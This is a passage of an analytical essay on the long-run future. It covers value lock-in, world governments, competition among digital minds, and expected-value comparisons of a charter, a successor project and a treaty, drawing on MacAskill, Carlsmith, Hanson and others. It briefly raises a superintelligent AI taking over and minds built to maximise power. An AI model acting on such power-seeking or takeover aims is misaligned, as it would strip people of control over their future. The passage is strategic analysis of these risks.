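Values could also last if life extension keeps the same rulers in office. MacAskill adds that people who could edit their own minds might make their religious or political beliefs unshakeable. Parents and companies could choose the values of the minds they create. A dictator whose subjects had been designed to sincerely support the regime would not need to spy on them.

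It is unclear how much an end to ageing would matter. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. But Bryan Caplan argues that new leaders were by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

A regime doesn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for 40 more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10 per cent per period, the regime has only a 35 per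 cent chance of getting through ten periods, which would cover more than 10,000 years.

An effect may therefore only have to survive until something makes it permanent. If an effect has a yearly chance r of disappearing and a yearly chance k of becoming locked in, the chance that lock-in comes first is k/(k + r). If r is 0.1 per cent, that chance is 91 per cent when k is 1 per cent and 9 per cent when k is 0.01 per cent. MacAskill suggests that the American founders could turn out to have shaped the very long run in this way, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforce institutions based on the founders' liberal ideas.

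### What could end a locked-in order

The risks to a stable order add up, so removing one may make little difference. Suppose storage errors would destroy an institution's values once in a billion years, natural disasters once in ten million years, and quarrels among its rulers once in a thousand years. The institution's expected life is just under 1,000 years, and perfect storage would add almost nothing.

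Quarrels may be hard to prevent, even among copies. A copied human would probably care more about its own comfort and survival than about the other copies', so even an army of Stalin's copies could split. An institution could try to build AI systems without such personal aims and have a central body settle disputes about what the institution's values require. But then anyone who corrupted the central body could control the rest. Hanson's doubt that large systems can keep their values uniform also applies here.

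Hanson also worries that a world government could decay because it would have no competitors. He thinks competition among the largest organisations has so far been the only robust remedy when systems decay or destroy themselves. AI officials might not become corrupt or lazy as human officials do, but bad rules could still accumulate if nobody could compare them with better ones.

But outside pressure has also brought regimes down. While Japan was largely isolated, its rulers almost completely suppressed guns, but they began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A government without neighbours could, as Caplan warned, stagnate for a very long time. If it never left Earth, the changing sun would still end complex life there in one or two billion years.

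Settlers could escape a world government's control by travelling too far for it to catch them. A cautious government might therefore forbid departures, or send its own probes first. Those probes could carry exact copies of its values and rules for settling disagreements when distant branches met again. If independent groups left before anyone could stop them, humanity might permanently lose the ability to act as one.

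Aliens could be at least as powerful as any civilisation from Earth, so meeting them could end the influence of present choices. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which first contact is probably billions of years away. The possibility of contact is therefore a serious objection to the claim that this influence could last trillions of years, but only a weak objection to the claim that it could last a million years.

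### Who would have influence

A singleton can give insiders more expected influence over the world than they would have in a multipolar one, and everyone else less. Suppose an adviser would have a 1 per cent chance of persuading a world ruler, or a 10 per cent chance of persuading the leader of one of 20 equal and secure powers. The adviser's expected influence is 1 per cent of the world under the ruler and 0.5 per cent in the multipolar world. An ordinary citizen might have a one-in-a-million chance of persuading the world ruler and a one-in-10,000 chance of persuading a leader at home. The citizen's expected influence is then one millionth of the world under the ruler and five millionths in the multipolar world.

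A low-competition world can be open to influence even if most people have little chance to influence it. But a singleton doesn't have to be closed to outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist all changes except those made through processes it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, a world democracy could prevent coups and still let its citizens change the laws.

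Most people's best opportunity to shape a low-competition world may come before anyone has secured lasting power. If defenders can hold star systems easily, the rule for distributing them could matter for as long as civilisation lasts. First come, first served would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Launching small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, so the distribution could happen soon after AI made such probes possible.

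MacAskill estimates that about a third of the expected variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, but it implies that important things are still undecided and that some may soon be settled, though not that any particular person can affect them.

### Whether rulers would reach the same values

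If all rulers eventually came to want the same world, it would hardly matter who won power, and present choices could affect only how soon that world came about. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected something like this. These readers thought even a dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and then doing it.

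There are some reasons to expect this. People with very different beliefs already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many moral disputes are partly about facts, and AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning. A ruler with billions of times today's wealth would also run out of ordinary selfish uses for it, so even a weak wish to do good might determine how the rest was spent.

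MacAskill and Moorhouse are not persuaded. Health and wealth help with almost any goal, so agreement about them may break down once people have plenty of both. Someone who valued only pleasure might want minds in a state of uniform bliss, while someone who valued the satisfaction of desires would find those minds almost worthless because they would hardly want anything. People also conform under pressure, as the Mormon church did in 1890 when the American government pressed it hard to give up polygamy and its president announced a revelation ending the practice.

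Wealth has not made billionaires especially generous so far. They own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. A ruler could also have selfish or ideological aims that no amount of wealth would satisfy, such as owning more galaxies than a rival or filling galaxies with shrines.

Part of the disagreement is about the nature of morality. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, rulers may learn them and find them too strange to act on, or even avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, advisers can correct a ruler's mistakes, but rulers who start with different values and reflect in different ways have no obvious reason to end up with the same values. Even two committed utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind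 produce them most efficiently.

This case against convergence relies on the authors' view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If many different societies would be nearly as good as one another, rough agreement might be enough. The authors' doubts about dictators don't depend on that view. Dictators are more likely than other people to be sadistic or narcissistic, according to MacAskill, and they never have to hear an opposing argument. They could also ask their AI advisers how to achieve their aims without asking whether those aims were right.

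Who gains power, and on what terms, matters more when rulers are less likely to converge on the same values. If there were a 30 per cent chance that every possible ruler would reach the same values, the expected long-run effect of choosing a better ruler would be 30 per cent smaller. Persuading rulers to reflect at all might still be worthwhile.

### Compromise among different values

People who never agree can still trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other reachable galaxies, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of bargain is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential, even if the people with the best values are a small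 minority.

The gains from trade are smaller if two groups both want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Similar values can reduce the gains further. Two groups that want to fill the universe with temples, but to different gods, have less to offer each other than a religious group and a group that wants to preserve beautiful places.

Trade also requires that someone who holds the relevant values takes part. If one person in 1,000 holds a certain view, a council of ten people chosen at random has only a 1 per cent chance of including a supporter, while an assembly of 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. A small ruling group is therefore likely to leave out rare but important values, even if its members bargain fairly. Majority rule can also exclude minorities, if most voters ban something they don't care about but a minority values highly.

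Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless those who do care hand over resources. Carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy much of the future's value, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. A singleton might be able to outlaw threats, though people who expected to gain from them would have reason to oppose the law.

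### From flourishing to tyranny

A low-competition world could at best be rich and peaceful, and let people with very different ideals live as they wished. At worst, it could be a tyranny with no rivals, whose immortal ruler tortured enemies for entertainment. MacAskill thinks extreme cruelty is more likely under the kind of person who becomes a dictator than under an average person given the same power.

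Such a world could also go wrong in less dramatic ways. A government might prevent war and poverty while its founders' moral views stay fixed, because parents and companies design each new generation to share them. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, it could stop unnoticed in a society of ageless or carefully designed minds. Such a society might also treat its digital workers badly. They might be no more able to resist than chickens, which can't organise or strike, because a designer could create workers that never complained about being servants.

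Hanson fears that a central ruler would hold back expansion, because distant settlements would be hard to control. He would accept the risks of central rule if every alternative were almost worthless, but he doesn't think competition is nearly that bad. He prefers to test new institutions on a small scale and copy the ones that work. A singleton would have to tolerate such experiments, including some that might make it look bad.

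Carlsmith is uneasy about restricting power-maximisers, and enforcing such restrictions could create another danger. To stop these actors before they became strong, a government would need powers to find out what its citizens wanted and what kinds of minds they were building. A later government with worse aims could use the same powers to find its critics.

Refusing to lock anything in is also risky, because the next ruler would be free to lock in whatever they chose. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking over permanently, and that a few basic rights might be worth fixing for a very long time. But it is hard to know which rules deserve this. The American constitution of 1787, for example, prohibited Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808, and its framers could have made that clause permanent if they had had an army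 of loyal AI enforcers.

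## What the argument implies for decisions

A group that wants to influence the long-run future might write a charter for a world government, help design the digital minds that will compete for resources, or negotiate a treaty that limits the competition. The simple formula for an act's expected gain can compare the first two, but it cannot evaluate the treaty because it treats the probability of a high-competition world as fixed.

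### The missing term

In that formula, q is the probability of a high-competition world, and H and L are an act's effects in high-competition and low-competition worlds. Let d be the amount by which the act lowers q, and let D be the value of a low-competition world minus the value of a high-competition one. Then:

expected gain = q × H + (1 − q) × L + d × D

The new term is the change in probability times the difference in value between the two kinds of world. An act that lowers q and also improves one of the worlds has a small extra effect, d × (L − H), because the improvement applies at the new probabilities. If d is 0.02, L is 5 and H is zero, the extra effect is 0.1 points.

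Suppose q is 0.8 and a low-competition world is 40 points better than a high-competition one:

| Act | What it does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Adds 5 points in low-competition worlds | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Successor project | Adds 2 points in high-competition worlds | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Treaty | Lowers q from 0.80 to 0.78 | 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 |

If low-competition worlds were 40 points worse instead, the treaty's expected gain would be −0.8, and more skilful negotiators would do more harm. The other two acts would keep their gains, because those gains don't depend on which kind of world is better.

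The ranking also changes with q:

| q | Charter | Successor project | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The charter is the best option when q is below about 0.71, and the successor project is best above that. The treaty beats the successor project when q is below 0.4 and beats the charter when q is above 0.84, but it is never the best option. For the treaty to be best at a q of 0.8, it would have to lower q by more than four percentage points.

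Treating the treaty's gain as constant is a simplification. When q is 0.99, lowering it by two points would triple the chance of a low-competition world, which is a lot to expect of one treaty. If the treaty instead raised the odds of low competition by about 13 per cent at every value of q, it would lower q by three points when q is 0.5, for a gain of 1.2. When q is 0.99, it would lower q by only about an eighth of a point, for a gain of 0.05.

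If strong competition erased every early difference, the successor project would achieve nothing, and only the charter and the treaty would remain as options. With these numbers, someone more than 84 per cent sure of strong competition would do better to make low-competition worlds more likely than to improve them, provided that those worlds are better than strong-competition ones.

### How much better a low-competition world would be

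Estimates of D differ enough to reverse the ranking of the three acts. The essayist's guess that a future under continued competition would be 10 per cent as good as one under human control implies a D of 90, if the future under human control is worth 100. A reader of Carlsmith's talk thought that leaving power-maximisers unrestrained would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent, which implies a D of about 20. If q is 0.8, the treaty would be the best act on the first estimate, with a gain of 1.8, and the worst on the second, with a gain of 0.4.

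Both estimates compare a competitive future with a fairly good low-competition one, but some low-competition worlds would be tyrannies. Suppose a competitive future is worth 10 points, a free society without strong competition 50, and a cruel and permanent tyranny −100. If every low-competition world were free, D, the expected value of a low-competition future minus that of a competitive one, would be 40. With a 20 per cent chance of tyranny, D falls to 10, and above about 27 per cent it is negative.

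The value of an act that reduces competition depends on the kind of low-competition world it would bring about. A treaty that several democracies could enforce on one another is more likely than a conquest to lead to a free society. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith warned that people who want to restrain competition may not get the kind of restraint they prefer. They might get a totalitarian government, or one that, like an old guild, does its job badly and keeps everyone else out.

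### Aiming at more than survival

The formula assumes that civilisation survives. Many people who care about the long run have made survival their main aim, partly because of Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok. Under this rule, people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

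In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against this rule. They divide an act's value into two parts that resemble the terms above. The first is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value that a future without catastrophe would have had without the act. The second is the change in that value, multiplied by the probability of avoiding catastrophe.

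Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control and lack of diversity would make the future 5 per cent worse for as long as the government lasted. If a surviving future is worth 100 points without the government, the expected value is 99 points without it and 95 with it, yet under Maxipok the government is still the better choice because it removes the risk of extinction.

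Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or about equally good, because there would then be little to gain except by avoiding the worthless ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this condition "Dichotomy" and examine three reasons for believing it. One is that any decent civilisation would eventually work out what is best and do it. They doubt that even a dictator with perfect advice would do this.

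Goodness may have an upper limit, so that a happy society of a hundred billion people would already be close to the best possible future. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. If so, bad futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are, and reducing the risk of the worst ones might matter most.

Finally, the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, which would make every future without it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than the rest. But few people would give up ten years as good as the best moments of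 their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by years of feeling nothing much.

Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the others, different groups may share the resources. Increasing the share of star systems controlled by the groups that use them best from 30 to 31 per cent would bring the future about one percentage point closer to the best possible one, without averting a catastrophe.

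Competition could also make Dichotomy true by pushing every surviving society into the same form. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that evolutionary forces could be so strong, since future people will probably understand them and coordinate to stop them. But Assadi's earlier paper leaves open whether such coordination would succeed, so MacAskill and Assadi's case against Maxipok is more secure for worlds with little competition. If strong competition led to a single outcome, little would be left to influence except whether civilisation survives and whether competition stays strong.

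*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* by MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if we survive, the future achieves 10 per cent of its potential. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10 per cent, while ensuring a perfect future if we survive would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large.

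That ratio compares the sizes of two whole problems, and nobody can solve either completely. In the same example, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 per cent of the maximum, and raising quality by one point adds 0.8 per cent. Work on quality is therefore better only if a point of quality takes less than eight times the resources of a point of survival. MacAskill accepts that it is much less clear how tractable such work is. He also says that the argument fails for people who think a catastrophe is very likely.

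MacAskill and Assadi suggest widening the aim from existential risks to "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. If q is 0.8, and competitive futures are worth 10 points and others 50, the expected value is 18 points and the threshold is 0.018 points. The treaty's gain of 0.8 points is more than 40 times that. A treaty, charter or successor project on this scale would need the work of governments or large movements, and any one person's share would be tiny.

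### What people could actually do

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists possible measures, including better governance of projects to build superintelligence, rights for AI systems, and rules for space. Forethought acknowledges that the case for trying to improve the future depends on how convincing these measures turn out to be.

One option is to influence the values and accountability of the actors most likely to prevail. In Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, because human labour soon becomes worthless and whoever spends most on running AI systems can think better than anyone else. Reformers could try to make AI companies and governments answerable to courts and legislatures while human workers, soldiers and taxpayers still have some leverage. They could also try to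 influence the character developers give their AI systems.

Such reforms mainly add to L. They depend on the reformers knowing who will prevail and on the new rules still applying when that happens. A law that binds the three leading companies achieves little if a fourth overtakes them. Under strong competition, accountability would last only if it put its adopters at little disadvantage or helped them, for example by making customers and allies trust them.

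Agreements that limit competition work mainly by lowering q. Carlsmith's examples include limits on space settlement, reproduction and military build-up, and a ban on creating minds with power-maximising values. These assume that low competition is better and that someone can stop cheats. The ban would also need a threshold. A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that no full power-maximisers exist yet and that the first minds of this kind will probably maximise power only partly. Carlsmith replied that the pressure towards full power-maximisation would remain, so selection would presumably favour minds just below the legal threshold.

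Another listener asked whether a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose to fully developed power-maximisers, but guessed that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach.

Early rules on property, copying and settlement could also have lasting effects. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, governments will probably soon give AI systems some rights, such as the right to make contracts, because this is economically useful. These first decisions could set precedents for a time when almost all beings are digital. For example, if the law gave every copy a vote, whoever copied fastest would win elections. Requiring each family of copies to share one vote would remove this advantage.

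A commenter on MacAskill's post objected that giving digital beings rights might immediately disempower humans, who would be hopelessly outnumbered. Another replied that a world full of happy digital beings would still be flourishing. People who disagree about whether that outcome is good would want different copying rules, even if they agreed about how competition works.

Property rules can add to H as well as L, as long as owners keep what they have.

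Creating successors whose flourishing would be valuable is the option best suited to high-competition worlds. If a competitive future is worth 10 points, the successor project in the table would raise it to 12. Uploads would be the clearest example of such successors because they would start with human values, but AI systems will probably reach human level first. Researchers would then need to find out which features of human and animal brains are worth copying into AI systems.

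This assumes that competition has more than one possible outcome and that the valuable features survive it. The safest features to build in may be those that help with the work, or at least don't hinder it, such as contentment. Good successors would also be insurance in case other efforts fail. MacAskill suggests that even if a superintelligent AI took over, people might already have influenced it to treat humans well and build a better civilisation than it otherwise would have.

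The remaining option is to gain time. MacAskill and Assadi suggest international limits on the computing power used for AI, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that make major treaties lapse unless their members renew them. The aim is to reach what MacAskill calls "viatopia", a society that has very little existential risk, keeps many possible futures open and decides carefully among them. People can work towards it without knowing what the best future looks like. He considers this an advantage because utopian movements did so much harm in the twentieth century.

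Suppose a permanent rule has a 60 per cent chance of making the future 5 points better and a 40 per cent chance of making it 5 points worse, for an average gain of 1 point. If ten years of study raised the chance of a good outcome to 80 per cent, the average gain would be 3 points. If someone else might settle the matter first, in a way that neither helped nor hurt, waiting would still be better unless the chance of that was more than two-thirds. If their decision would make the future 5 points worse, acting now would be better once that chance was more than 25 per cent.

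Delay makes sense only if the people who wait will learn something and reckless rivals will have to wait too. Even a worldwide delay might not last, because the institutions that enforce it could decay.

### Planning for the worlds one can influence

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a post about surviving advanced AI, recommends a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering that has the same structure as the argument for low-competition worlds. A player who is far behind will almost certainly lose if she tries to limit the damage. She does better to work out which cards could still save her (her "outs") and play as though she will draw one.

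Some commenters replied that a card player knows what is in her deck, while someone planning for the future does not know all the outs, or ways to still win. One added that if an out is that the next few turns will be milder than expected, ordinary good play is usually better than playing for a particular card. Similarly, competition might stay weak for reasons nobody has thought of, and a group that had staked everything on the constitution of a world government would be badly prepared for that.

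The post warns against relying on "comfortable improbabilities", which it distinguishes from things that have to go right in any successful plan. The danger grows with each assumption. If q is 0.8, someone who plans only for low competition is planning for an outcome with a 20 per cent chance. Suppose the charter also needs a democratic world government, founders who read it and successors who keep it, each with a 50 per cent chance given the others. If the charter is worth 5 points only when all of this happens, its expected gain is 0.125 points, compared with 1.0 if low competition were enough.

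The formula prevents this mistake only if people fill it in honestly. L has to be an average over all low-competition worlds, including those in which the plan fails, and the planner still has to multiply it by 1 − q. Someone who has spent years imagining the plan working may find both steps difficult.

Another commenter worried about desperate plans, because a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to think of than one that solves the problem, and it can look reasonable to someone who has tacitly assumed that there is no other way. A different reader imagined a hundred people getting in one another's way as each acted on the assumptions under which their own plan could succeed. Both concerns are good reasons to prefer actions that would still be acceptable if the planner's view of competition were wrong.

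### Acts that help in one world and hurt in another

Suppose a country stops developing more capable AI until it can check its systems' goals. If competition is weak, the pause makes the future 5 points better because careful people are in charge. If competition is strong, the pause lets someone less careful take the lead and makes the future 2 points worse. If q, the probability of strong competition, is 0.8, the expected gain is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6. Someone who considered only the case of weak competition would see only the benefit.

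The country could reduce the damage by pausing only while inspectors confirm that its rivals have paused too. It would give up some of the benefit, since the rivals may refuse, but it would no longer fall behind. If this conditional pause is worth 2 points in low-competition worlds and nothing in high-competition ones, its expected gain is 0.4 points.

An act can also be less valuable than it looks because it matters mainly in unusually bad worlds. MacAskill notes that a world where people have succeeded in reducing a large risk of extinction is more likely than most to be going badly in other ways, for example through a war between great powers. Similarly, a treaty makes the difference between strong and weak competition only where the powers would otherwise have failed to agree. The peace that follows may be fragile, so D may be smaller than a comparison of average worlds suggests.

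### Whether limiting competition is feasible and safe

Assadi expects value erosion to be comparatively intractable. His measure of tractability is close to the largest d that anyone could achieve. If all the world's efforts lowered q by only a tenth of a percentage point, they would be worth 0.04 points in the earlier example, far less than either the charter or the successor project.

Carlsmith also wonders whether restraining competition is possible. A government would have to foresee new kinds of competitors, prevent conflict within its own institutions, and guard against selection at many levels, from states down to habits of thought. It would also have to let people keep learning and changing their minds without letting in the competition it was set up to prevent. On balance, he still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint, at least on power-maximisers.

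A campaign for a world government could do more harm than good if it raises the risk of tyranny. With the values used earlier (10 points for a competitive future, 50 for a free society and −100 for a tyranny), the expected value is 15 points when q, the probability of a competitive future, is 0.8 and a low-competition world has a 10 per cent chance of being a tyranny. If the campaign lowers q to 0.78 but the powers it creates raise that chance to 13 per cent, the expected value falls to about 14.5, even though low-competition worlds are still better on average than competitive ones.

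For Assadi, coordination among several powers may be a more promising aim than a world government. Rival governments would remain, so people could compare their own government with others and have somewhere to flee, which makes a worldwide tyranny less likely. But more governments could also break the agreement, so a campaigner may have to accept a smaller d to get a larger D.

### What should change the estimates

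Learning more about q before choosing can be useful. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.95. A group that can't learn the true value should choose the successor project, for an average gain of 1.6. If it could learn the value first, it would choose the charter at 0.65, for a gain of 1.75, and the successor project at 0.95, for a gain of 1.9. Those gains average about 1.83, so the information is worth a little over 0.2 points.

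Successful inspections would be among the best reasons to lower q. If rival powers let one another inspect their data centres for a decade, and the inspectors caught attempts to cheat, agreements on more dangerous subjects would look more realistic. Cheap and reliable methods for checking what an AI system wants would also lower q, because careful actors would then lose little ground to careless ones. Repeated failures at either inspection or checking should raise q.

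Evidence that defenders have the advantage in space would also lower q and make good early rules for settlement more valuable. A reader who puts the loss from unrestrained power-maximisers at only 20 per cent would still want serious safeguards while this remains uncertain.

Some observations change several terms at once. A podcast from Forethought discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Such a lead might let one country set the rules for space, which would be a reason to lower q. The lead would also give whoever governed that country more influence, so making its government accountable would matter more. If the government became less accountable anyway, D would fall.

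Researchers might be able to measure H on a small scale, much as Lenski did with bacteria. They could give populations of AI agents different laws or customs, let them compete for computing time, and see whether the differences disappear. If the populations became equally productive but still differed in how they treated their members, that would support working on successors. If their treatment of members also converged, that would count against such work. A few years in a laboratory could not rule out much slower changes.

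The best evidence about L may be what happens to the first laws on digital minds. If these laws survive changes of government and other countries copy them, that would suggest that early rules last. If each new government rewrote them, the expected life of an early rule would be short, and reformers would do better to wait until they could make a rule permanent.

D may be the hardest to learn about, because it depends on what it is like to be a highly competitive mind. A convincing theory of consciousness would help, especially if it showed whether the most productive systems feel anything and whether fear or enjoyment makes them work better. If they turned out to enjoy their work, a competitive future would look better and a treaty to prevent it would be worth less. The treaty could be worth more than anything else in the comparison if fear made them more productive.
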